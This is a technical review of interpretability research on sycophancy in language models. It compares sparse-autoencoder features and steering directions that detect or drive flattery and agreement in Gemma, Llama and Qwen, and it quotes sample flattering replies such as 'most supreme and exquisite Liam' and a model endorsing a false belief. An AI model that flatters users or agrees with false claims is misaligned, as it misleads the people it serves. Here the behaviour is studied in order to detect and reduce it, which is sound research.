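A feature counted as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation of them, and clearly ahead of the rest of the vocabulary. On average, about a quarter of Gemma 2 features passed. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Involvement in attention followed roughly the opposite pattern, peaking in the middle. This suggests that many middle-layer features influence which information the model combines, an effect that a list of promoted words can't capture.

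Ablation supported both parts of the account. Removing a semantic feature from Gemma 2 9B or Meta's Llama 3.1 8B changed the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature of similar size, active at the same position, changed that logit by at most about 0.13. Removing features identified from the weights as directing attention also affected attention much more than removing comparison features did. In every layer tested, the median ratio of the two effects was at least 43 for features that change what a position attends to, and at least 9 for features that attract attention from later positions. The tests used the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so the effects may be smaller on other texts.

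Gemma 2's weights may also explain why the logit lens gives readable lists in its early layers. The model uses one matrix both to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a direction that marks the word "primary" in the input also points to "primary" in the output. Llama 3.1 8B has two separate matrices, and almost none of its early features point to a coherent group of output tokens. An input score based on the output vocabulary would probably miss many early-layer detectors in a model with separate matrices.

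### Describing effects by meaning, context and strength

The automated agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the word lists by describing a feature's triggers and effects in ordinary language. To test a description of the triggers, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature and some closely related texts that shouldn't. To test a description of the effects, the agent changes the feature's activation in a text where it is already active, and a language model judges whether the tokens that became more likely fit the description.

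Most of the team's experiments used Gemma 2 2B. Among features with reliable descriptions of both triggers and effects, 70.7% had triggers and effects with different meanings. The team illustrates this with a feature that activates on cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Similarly, a feature might activate on a user's own work and promote warm superlatives. It would look like a feature for amateur poetry if it were labelled only by its triggers.

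This method suits flattery better than a fixed word list does, because the related texts could include deserved praise and insults phrased as compliments. But it still measures effects by which next tokens become more likely, which isn't enough to tell whether a whole reply is flattering.

A feature's effects can also vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, near the middle of the model, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. The changes seldom lay along a single direction. Features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had effects with some structure, usually spread over several directions. Features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, because the word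 to copy differed each time.

A feature for flattering the user might resemble the copying features in promoting different words in different contexts, such as "lyrical" for a poem, "elegant" for a proof and "visionary" for a business plan. Averaging the logit changes over all three would dilute each effect, even though the feature increased flattery each time. Rating each reply for flattery would avoid this problem, since all three words would count as the same behaviour.

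The effect of steering a feature also depends on the strength used. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features that affect a model's tone. They labelled one feature in Gemma 2 2B by the texts that activated it most strongly, in which an AI system disclaims human qualities. When they steered the feature in the negative direction, the model stopped disclaiming and spoke as a collective "we", and its replies stayed coherent. They also steered a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Without steering, that model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. At the highest strength it gave none, and at half that strength some replies took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher.

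A single steered reply therefore shows what a feature does at only one strength. A feature that causes flattery at five times its maximum might cause friendliness at twice its maximum, or formality when the sign is reversed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common checks for broken text, which detect loops and abnormal length, can miss a collapse in vocabulary. Some steered replies passed with only a third of the normal variety of words. Experiments on flattery are especially vulnerable to this error, because a reply that cycles through "amazing", "incredible" and "wonderful" could be rated highly flattering even if it is barely coherent.

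### Readable features and features that steer

If the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effects, features with clear labels shouldn't be much better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, using 90 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each sampled feature from examples, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

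They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is calculated from every pair of autoencoders. A pair agrees if the autoencoder with the more interpretable features also steers better. The coefficient is 1 if all pairs agree, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The result was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs agreed. The link was strongest for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token and disappeared for those with several hundred.

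Wang and colleagues then selected features for steering by a new criterion, token confidence, which needs no word list. For the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, they compute

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

and measure how much $C_k$ changes when they amplify the feature. Despite its name, a lower value means a more confident model. The best results came with $k=1$, where only the most likely token counts. If amplifying a feature raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. Features with large changes in either direction are candidates for steering.

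For Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with token confidence. For Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. Part of the advantage may come from the procedure, because the team tried several groups of high-ranking features for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

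These coefficients compare whole autoencoders, so they don't give the chance that a particular feature with a clear label will steer the model. They do show that choosing an autoencoder for its readable features is a poor way to get good steering. Token confidence can identify a feature that strongly affects the next token, but it doesn't show whether the effect is praise, abuse or a change of language, so an experimenter looking for flattery would still have to read the replies.

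### A detector that doesn't steer

All these scores compare what a feature responds to with what it changes. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a feature for which the two differ especially widely. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as what the capital of Norlandia is, and 50 about real ones. The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented entities, even though a simple classifier trained on its residual stream could separate the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards.

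Feature F15356, in layer 22, was active on 88% of the invented entities and on none of the real ones. If the model used this feature to decide when to admit ignorance, amplifying it should have produced more refusals. The team amplified it by a factor of up to 50, and the number of refusals didn't change. The only effect they report is that the model gave two fewer correct answers about real entities.

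F15356 is the clearest example here of a feature that detects something without driving the related behaviour. However, it detects an unfamiliar name, not the refusal that the experimenters hoped it would cause. The equivalent for flattery would be a feature that detects weak work or a user hoping for approval, rather than flattery itself. Such a feature could predict flattering replies very well, yet amplifying it might not produce more of them.

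Other interventions gave mixed results. A difference-in-means direction between invented and real entities separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse less often. A direction built from output tokens promoted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The" and "Paris", and cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. So the finding that detection fails to control the output holds for F15356, but only partly for the output-token direction.

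### The angle between detecting and controlling

Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a direction that detects invented entities and one that controls refusal. The cosine of the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For detection, the team used the direction built from cautious and confident openings. For control, they built another from openings typical of refusals, such as "No" and "cannot", and of compliant answers, such as "Yes". The measurement did not include the direction of F15356.

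The cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so these two are slightly aligned but close to perpendicular. Instruction tuning barely changed the value, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The team takes this consistency as a sign that pretraining determines the geometry.

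The word lists may offer a simpler explanation. Each direction is the average of the weights for one set of tokens minus the average for another, with five tokens in each set for detection and four for refusal. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions and "The" is on the opposing side of both, while "It" is on different sides. Each shared token contributes $\tfrac15\times\tfrac14=0.05$ to the product $u\cdot v$, positive for "I" and "The" and negative for "It". If all tokens had weights of equal length, perpendicular to one another, the cosine would be

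$$\frac{0.05+0.05-0.05}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}}\approx 0.11$$

in any model. Real token weights aren't perpendicular, so this is only a rough check. But it comes close to the measured values for the two sizes of Gemma 2, 0.12 and 0.13, which suggests that much of the alignment could come from the choice of words.

Galeone and colleagues rejected the idea that a wide angle between the detecting and controlling directions means a behaviour is hard to steer through its detector. One reason was a comparison with a behaviour that is easy to steer. When Gemma outputs JSON, a common data format, it normally puts marks around it to set it off as a block of code. A single direction predicts whether the marks will appear and, when added, removes them every time. The cosine is 1 here only because the same direction fills both roles. When the team built the detector separately, from the model's activity,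 the cosine was near chance, as it was for invented entities.

There is also no single detecting direction to measure the angle from. The difference-in-means direction and the one built from tokens both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, yet the angle between them was also about 83 degrees. In Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine was 0.20, still far from alignment, but the model refused to answer every question about an invented entity. The angle didn't reveal how that model gets from recognising the name to refusing.

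The two behaviours did differ on a functional test of whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The direction that controls formatting marks detected them almost perfectly. The refusal direction was a much weaker detector. It ranked an invented entity above a real one only about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

The same caution applies to flattery, including when directions taken while a model reads are compared with directions taken while it answers. A direction that detects flattery may still affect replies through later layers, even if it is nearly perpendicular to one that produces flattery. An experimenter has to change each direction and measure the flattery in the replies, then check whether the direction that produces flattery also tracks it in text the model only reads.

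## Sycophancy features selected from text: labels and graded replies

An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to steer with each one and read the results, so researchers looking for a flattery feature usually start from text. They search the features' labels for a word such as "sycophantic", or they compare how active each feature is on more and less flattering replies. Both methods select features by when they are active, which is evidence that the features detect flattery, but finding one that causes flattery takes a further experiment.

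### How features get their labels

Most labels come from an automated procedure. A program runs a large collection of text through the model and records the passages that activate each feature most strongly. It then gives the top few passages, with the activation at each token, to a second language model, which writes a short description of the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such labels for the features of many open models.

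The second model's label is a guess about what the feature detects, based mostly on the strongest activations and not on what happens when someone raises the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but that makes the model write about war when raised. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but a label based on the activating texts would mention only competition.

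A feature's label also depends on the collection of text. If nothing in the collection activates a feature, researchers call it dead and it gets no useful label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for a sample of supposedly dead features in Gemma 2 2B and activated 62% of those in the residual stream. A feature for praising a chatbot's user could be overlooked in the same way if the collection contained few conversations with chatbots.

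### A search for the word "sycophantic"

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, used labels to track sycophancy through a model's reasoning. They asked six models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint such as "I think the answer is" or a remark that a Stanford professor favoured some option. The hint always named an option the model hadn't chosen, and never the correct one. A model counted as sycophantic if it switched to the suggested option. This measure is close to sycophantic agreement, but it includes moral and cultural questions that have no correct answer.

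Reasoning step by step usually made the models harder to sway. When Qwen 2.5 7B had originally been right, it switched to the professor's option 83.9% of the time if it answered directly and 20.7% of the time if it reasoned first.

To see what changed inside the three open models, the team searched Neuronpedia for "sycophantic" and selected the 50 features with the most closely related labels for each model. The published lists contain only 33 features for Llama 3.1 8B, 29 for Qwen and 20 for Gemma 2 9B. Some labels fit well, such as "people pleasing", "insincerity or flattery" and "receiving compliments". Others include "presidential", "Democratic", "tragic", "power struggles", the word "follow", and references to fans of a sports team.

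The team divided each piece of reasoning into 100 equal segments and added up each feature's activation in every segment. They then averaged the results separately for 50 cases in which reasoning had stopped the model from following the hint and 50 in which the model ended up following it. In the first group, the features were active early, dropped sharply within the first half and stayed low. In the second group, they declined less, and some grew stronger towards the end.

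These curves show that the combined activity of the selected features correlates with the outcome, but not that the features contributed to it, because the team didn't change any feature. A model that ends up accepting a suggestion tends to keep endorsing it while reasoning, so a feature that merely detects endorsement would also stay active. The team also didn't compare the selected features with randomly chosen ones, many of which might become less active as a model moves from restating a question to working out the answer.

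Feng and colleagues scaled each feature's curve separately, so a weakly active feature can look as prominent as a strongly active one. They call this analysis illustrative and base their main conclusion on a trained version of the logit lens, which directly measures the model's preference between two answers.

Labels can still help in choosing what to steer with. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a difference-in-means direction for sycophancy in Llama 3 8B from 50 pairs of examples. More than 100 features contributed to it, but a language model classified only eight as relevant based on their labels. The team subtracted the irrelevant features and added 12 others with suitable labels. The number of sycophantic answers to 50 open questions rose from 10 to 17.

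This suggests that labels carry some information about effects, although a difference of seven answers is small and the team didn't try adding 12 randomly chosen features. The result also concerns agreement rather than praise, since the example labels are about consensus and affirmation, and the steered model told a questioner that believing the sky is green is "a valid perspective".

### Labels based on output

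Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose describing a feature by its output as well. One of their methods applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives the resulting words to the second language model. The other clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text, averages the change in each token's logit, and gives the second model the tokens whose logits changed most. Only the clamping method intervenes on the running model. Both methods take far less computation than searching a large collection of text.

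The team tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the team steered the model separately with the feature and with each of two randomly chosen features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

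Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test than descriptions based on changed tokens. They usually did worse on the output test, though sometimes only slightly. For features in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test 56.4% of the time, and those based on changed tokens passed 25.4% of the time. On the output test, the pass rates were 49.6% and 53.1%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best descriptions.

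Such a description would at least show a researcher that a feature active on compliments promotes, say, sarcasm. But it would have the same weaknesses as Arad and colleagues' output score, because it reduces an effect to a list of tokens, and the random snippets contain no user to flatter.

### Seven grades of reply

Another approach is to make text that varies in how sycophantic it is, instead of using the labels. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. Their prompts introduce a fictional person with strong opinions, then ask a multiple-choice question with one answer that person would obviously prefer.

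The model first wrote a neutral reply, grade 0. It was then prompted to rewrite the reply to be more agreeable, enthusiastic and complimentary while keeping the core information. Three such rewrites, each starting from the latest version, gave grades +1, +2 and +3. Three increasingly dismissive and critical rewrites gave grades −1, −2 and −3.

The results are extreme. One fictional user, Liam, is a barista who believes bands lose their artistry when they sign to a major label. The neutral reply compliments him on his passion for underground music. The +1 reply calls him a "genius in residence of vintage sounds", and the +3 reply opens with "most supreme and exquisite Liam". The −3 reply suggests he may be unable to think critically. Many replies at both ends of the scale break down into long strings of near-synonyms.

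The team had a language model rate 175 replies, 25 at each grade, for several qualities on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages show what the rewrites changed:

| Grade | Overt flattery | Positive sentiment | Politeness | Submissive language | Conformity to the user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
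| 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 0.04 | 1.56 |
| +1 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.68 |
| +2 | 4.00 | 3.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| +3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Overt flattery reaches the top of the scale at the first rewrite. The later rewrites add submissive language and make the replies less polite and less focused on the user's beliefs. The grades therefore mainly measure sycophantic praise, and replies at the top three grades differ more in style than in whether they flatter.

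Bohacek and colleagues don't name the model that wrote these replies, but it was almost certainly Llama. They say all their experiments use Llama, and the rewriting prompt addresses the model as the author of the previous version. They also treat the warm tone of the neutral replies as evidence of a sycophantic tendency in "the instruction-tuned model".

It is less clear whether Llama was writing or rereading the replies when the team recorded its activity. In estimating how much computation was needed, the team assumes that the activations come from the writing stage. In that case, Llama's context included an instruction to be more sycophantic and an earlier draft, and a feature could have been responding to either. If Llama reread the finished replies, the data show only what it detects in them. The experiment includes no flattery by people or other models, so it can't show whether the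 same features respond to it.

### The monotonicity rule

The team recorded Llama's residual stream at layer 19 of 32 and passed it through a public autoencoder with 65,536 features. For each feature $j$ they computed the average activation $\bar a_j$ at each grade, and kept the feature as sycophantic if

$$\bar a_j^{(0)}\le\bar a_j^{(+1)}\le\bar a_j^{(+2)}\le\bar a_j^{(+3)}.$$

A mirror-image rule, from 0 to −3, selected features for rejection. The team calls both groups "cascading linear features", although the rule requires only that the averages never fall, so they need not rise linearly.

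This is a weak requirement, since four averages in random order would meet it one time in 24, or for about 2,700 of 65,536 features. At the 11 layers the team examined, between 30% and 36% of the individual entries in the residual stream also rose or fell steadily across the grades. Seven averages in random order would do so about once in 2,500 cases. The rewrites evidently shift much of the model's internal state, so many features can follow the grades without any special connection to flattery.

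### Mismatched labels

A keyword search of feature labels can miss most of the features associated with sycophancy. Bohacek and colleagues list 15 such features with their original labels, and only one label mentions flattery. Others refer to God's omnipresence, icons in programming, victims trembling with fear, instructions for throat care involving lozenges, and list markers in German and Russian.

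The team wrote new labels based on the graded replies. They relabeled the feature for God's omnipresence "Sycophantic elevation using divine, ultimate, and cosmic grandiosity and praise". The new label for the throat-care feature describes praise that calls someone's words sweet or nectar-like, and the new label for the trembling feature describes exaggerated awe.

The new labels fit these replies better than the original labels do, but they may not be more accurate descriptions of the features. The trembling feature is active where the writer trembles at the user's name, and the icon feature is active on "icon" and "iconic". These features may respond to trembling and icons in any text, as their original labels suggest. In a set of texts where trembling appears mostly in flattery, a feature for trembling will look like a feature for flattery. The team would have to test the new labels on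 ordinary text about frightened people or computer icons to find out which labels are right.

Like the old labels, the new ones come only from activating texts, so they are still claims about detection.

### How well the features detect sycophancy

To test detection, the team trained simple classifiers on the selected features' activations to sort replies by grade (−3, 0 or +3). The best classifier was right 98.3% of the time on new replies to prompts of the same kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that judged the text of the replies, was right 60.0% of the time, or 63.9% when given examples.

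The comparison is less favourable to the features than it looks. The classifier was trained on replies from the same procedure and learned to recognise their grades. Gemini instead judged whether each reply validated the user's premise, disputed it or did neither. Many replies at grade 0, the neutral grade, do validate the user. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the grade 0 replies for sycophancy on a scale from −10 to 10, and they averaged 6.04. A judge who classified both extremes perfectly but called every neutral reply sycophantic would score 66.7%, even if a human reader agreed with every verdict.

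A classifier with access to Llama's internal state can also easily tell worship from insults. Classifiers that used the raw residual stream, without an autoencoder, were 94.5% to 97.3% accurate at every layer tested, including layer 5. A classifier that used autoencoder features without the monotonicity rule matched the best result of 98.3%.

The rule seemed to help more on new subjects. On three sets of prompts about culture, office life and policy outside the United States, the best classifier with the rule scored 98.3% to 100%, and the classifiers without it scored 88.3% to 96.7%. Each set had 20 scenarios and three grades, so presumably 60 replies, and the gap between 90% and 100% would be six replies.

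### Controls for style, politeness and sentiment

The features could be responding to length, politeness or a cheerful tone rather than flattery. Length is unlikely to explain the results, because the neutral replies were the longest, at about 454 tokens, compared with 370 at grade +3. To examine the other qualities, the team summed the selected features' activations on each reply and correlated the total with the ratings. They repeated this with 1,000 random, equally large sets of other features.

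The selected features had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery, compared with an average of 0.19 for the random sets. The correlations were 0.69 and 0.17 for positive sentiment, and 0.33 and 0.21 for politeness. On the new subjects, the selected features' correlation with flattery was still 0.67, but their correlation with politeness was no longer distinguishable from that of random features. Politeness alone is therefore a poor explanation of what the features detect.

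The features' correlations with conformity to the user's beliefs and failure to correct the user's mistakes were close to zero. The features therefore track praise rather than agreement, even though the team describes sycophancy as a tendency to put a user's preferences above accuracy. This supports Vennemeyer and colleagues' distinction between the two behaviours. However, these prompts mostly ask for opinions, and failures to correct the user were rare at every grade, so there was little for a feature to track.

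The control doesn't separate flattery from positive sentiment. Average ratings for the two correlate at about 0.99 across the seven grades, so any feature that follows one will follow the other. The comparison with random features shows that the selected features respond to flattery, positive sentiment or a related quality, but not which one. Testing enthusiastic replies that don't praise the user, such as a glowing description of a holiday resort, would help to separate them. So would testing deserved praise for excellent work, but none of the prompts includes work that deserves it.

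### Whether rising with the grade is a sign of causing flattery

Bohacek and colleagues argue that features which rise steadily with the strength of a behaviour "are more likely causal than incidental correlates". They present this as an intuition, and it is somewhat plausible. If a feature causes flattery and its activation varies, higher activation should accompany more flattery, so a feature whose activation changes erratically from grade to grade is a poor candidate.

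A feature that detects flattery well but doesn't cause it will also be more active on replies with higher flattery grades. For example, a feature that only responds to superlatives will be more active on a reply with 30 of them than on a reply with three. A steady rise in activation is therefore evidence that a feature's link to flattery isn't accidental, but it isn't evidence that the feature causes flattery rather than detects it.

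The rule could even exclude a feature that causes flattery. For example, a feature might respond to a user's strong opinions and make the model more likely to flatter that user. Because the user's message is the same for all seven grades, the feature might be about equally active in each, and small random differences could put its averages in the wrong order. The higher grades also came from an explicit instruction to be more sycophantic, and the features involved in following that instruction may not be the ones that produce flattery when nobody asks for it.

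### Steering and the ELEPHANT benchmark

The study goes beyond detection in its steering experiment. While Llama answered, the team either clamped the selected features to zero, leaving the reconstruction error in place, or pushed them below their normal level. They compared the replies with those from other methods on 50 scenarios.

Bohacek and colleagues scored the replies on three of the four dimensions of ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2025 to measure how far a model protects a user's self-image. *Validation* means reassuring or affirming the user, *indirectness* means avoiding a plain answer or clear advice, and *framing* means accepting the user's assumptions without question. The fourth, siding with the user in a moral conflict, didn't apply to these prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each of the three was present in a reply, and the reply's score is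 the fraction present (0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1).

| Method | ELEPHANT score (lower is less sycophantic) |
|---|---|
| Best system prompt | 0.33 ± 0.24 |
| Other system prompt | 0.37 ± 0.21 |
| Persona vectors | 0.43 ± 0.21 |
| Features chosen without the rule, addition | 0.45 ± 0.26 |
| Features chosen without the rule, clamping | 0.47 ± 0.30 |
| Cascading features, best of five versions with subtraction | 0.37 ± 0.24 |
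| Cascading features, best of five versions with clamping | 0.33 ± 0.27 |

Persona vectors are directions for character traits, and here they act on the residual stream without an autoencoder. The best clamping result matched that of the best system prompt, which told the model to put facts above agreement.

The team doesn't define the plus-or-minus figures, but they must be standard deviations across scenarios. If 0.27 were the standard error of an average over 50 replies, the replies would have a standard deviation of about 1.9. If it were a 95% margin of error, their standard deviation would be about 0.97. Both are impossible, because scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5.

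With standard deviations, the uncertainty of each comparison is easy to estimate. For the best clamping version against persona vectors, the difference and its 95% margin are

$$(0.43-0.33)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.27^2+0.21^2}{50}}\approx0.10\pm0.095.$$

The advantage could range from almost nothing to about 0.2, assuming the two sets of replies are independent. If both methods answered the same 50 scenarios, a paired comparison might give a narrower range, but it would require the individual scores. The same calculation gives the tie with the best system prompt a margin of about 0.10 in either direction.

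The 0.33 is also the best (lowest) of ten scores, so some of its advantage is likely to be luck. The other four clamping versions scored between 0.42 and 0.48, and all ten versions averaged 0.40, close to the 0.43 for persona vectors. Testing the best version on new scenarios would show how much of its advantage remains.

Even a reliable difference wouldn't be evidence about flattery in particular, because none of the three dimensions measures exaggerated praise. Indirectness may even fall as flattery rises, since hedging almost disappeared from the most flattering rewrites, yet ELEPHANT counts an evasive answer as sycophantic. Removing the features could therefore improve the score without making the replies less flattering. The team could have checked this by rating the steered replies for overt flattery, as they did with the graded ones.

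The team didn't publish an average score for Llama without steering. They print one unsteered reply, which scored 0.67, but a single reply can't show how much clamping lowered sycophancy across the 50 scenarios. They also used random sets of the same number of features as a control for detection, but didn't clamp such sets to test whether disturbing layer 19 in any way has a similar effect.

The steering provides some evidence that detection alone couldn't. Clamping a feature to zero changes nothing unless the feature is on, so if the best version really did lower the score, some of the selected features must be active in Llama's ordinary replies and help cause what ELEPHANT measures. The result wouldn't show which ones, because the team clamped many features at once, and the score would also fall if a few of them caused sycophancy and hundreds only detected it. To find the causal features,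 an experimenter could clamp features one at a time on replies that flatter the user without any instruction to do so, and compare those that pass the monotonicity rule with equally active ones that fail it.

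## Praise inserted into replies: separating praise from agreement

Bohacek and colleagues' prompts gave the model few false claims to agree with, so they were a weak test of whether praise and agreement are separate. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues varied praise and agreement independently. They found a direction in the residual stream for each behaviour, then steered with each direction to see whether the other behaviour changed.

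These are difference-in-means directions, not autoencoder features, so the study can't show that any single feature detects or drives praise. The results are still relevant to features, because experimenters steer with both in the same way, by adding a vector to the model's activations. The main difference is that a difference-in-means direction can combine many features. When Wang, Wu and colleagues decomposed a sycophancy direction, they found that it combined more than 100.

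### Claims, answers and added praise

Each example consists of a user's claim, which may be true or false, and a reply that either repeats the claim or gives a different answer.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reply repeats the claim | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Reply differs from the claim | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The team kept only questions that the model could answer when asked neutrally. If $y^*$ is the correct answer, $y'$ the most probable alternative, and $y_1,\dots,y_{50}$ are 50 sampled answers, the model had to satisfy

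$$\log p(y^*)-\log p(y')\ge 1\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbf 1[y_i=y^*]\ge 0.8.$$

The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer and appear in at least 40 of the 50 samples. The questions came from nine datasets, including simple arithmetic, which countries cities are in, and translations of Spanish words.

The researchers then added praise to some of the replies, such as "That was such an insightful question". They varied the adjectives and sentence structures and included near misses such as "That's a passable question", which comments on the user's question without flattering anyone, and "perfectly adequate", which is faint praise despite the word "perfectly". They also included "terribly effective", which counts as praise despite the word "terribly". These controls make it less likely that the praise direction merely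 responds to certain words or to any remark about the user.

The team learned the direction by running the model on finished replies and recording its internal state at the last token, after the praise and the answer. The model didn't generate the praise itself, so this is evidence about detection. However, because the praise was in the assistant's turn, the model's state could reflect that this assistant flatters people, as well as that the text contains a compliment.

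### When each behaviour becomes detectable

To test detection, the team measured how far the model's internal state for each reply lay along a direction. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

In Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, the praise direction separated replies with and without praise from about layer 8 onward. The distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement only became clear in later layers, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier labeled 4,213 of 10,000 cases of sycophantic agreement as genuine agreement and only 24 as disagreement. In the late layers, it labeled 749 as genuine agreement. The models apparently represent agreement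 with the user in early layers and the truth of the claim only in later ones.

Praise may be easier to detect than agreement. A compliment is visible in the words of the reply, whereas "I think 18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic only because the arithmetic is wrong.

The team also compared the directions. For each behaviour, they computed one direction for each of nine datasets and extracted the main direction they shared. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer, and four other models showed the same pattern.

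The design of the examples partly explains this clean result. Praise appeared equally often with true and false claims, so agreement should largely cancel out of the praise direction. But this balance doesn't guarantee that the two directions will be separate. If praise and sycophantic agreement both raised a common signal for pleasing the user, that signal would remain in both directions and increase the cosine between them.

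### Steering praise and agreement separately

The team added each direction to the residual stream, one layer at a time, and measured all three behaviours, because a small overlap between two directions doesn't show that the model uses them independently. Without steering, Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with false claims and nearly always agreed with true ones, so the team steered towards sycophantic agreement and praise but away from genuine agreement.

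The table gives average changes across all layers, in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as any other behaviour. For this ratio, the team treated changes of less than 1 point in other behaviours as 1 point.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
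|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

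Praise steering had almost no effect on agreement in the two Qwen models. In Llama, it changed one kind of agreement by nearly 8 points, about a fifth of its effect on praise. Praise and agreement also remained separate on harder questions about common misconceptions. Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's false claim 49.8% of the time without steering and 50.0% of the time with an added praise direction learned from other data.

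These results bear on the reply in which Claude, with its praise feature clamped high, accepted a user's claim to have invented "Stop and smell the roses". In the Qwen models, at least, more praise doesn't automatically lead to more agreement. However, the team measured praise in separate one-word completions, described below, and didn't test whether a reply that opens with lavish praise is less likely to then correct the user.

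The study also shows that one direction can both detect praise and drive it. The team learned the direction from praise that the model had only read, and adding the direction made the model more likely to write praise. However, the direction could be the sum of one feature that detects praise and another that drives it. Splitting it into features and steering with each one would settle whether a single feature plays both roles.

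Even when one direction works for both detection and steering, it may not be the best choice for both. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in three models. The range ran from the difference-in-means direction to a version adjusted for variation within each class, which usually detects better. They compared steering effects at equal levels of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain difference in means than those that worked best for detection.

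Vennemeyer and colleagues removed each behaviour's directions from the recorded states. That behaviour could then no longer be detected, while the other two mostly could, which is a further check on the separation. They didn't test whether the model needs the praise direction in order to flatter, which would have required removing the direction while the model was writing.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ran a test of this kind on Gemma 2. They used system prompts to make the model sycophantic in three styles, one of them flattering. Adding the main directions of the flattering style to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour. The effect of removing them from a flattering run, minus the effect of removing random directions, was less than 1% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. The directions were enough to produce the style, but the model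 could evidently produce it without them.

### Detection at layer 8, steering from about layer 20

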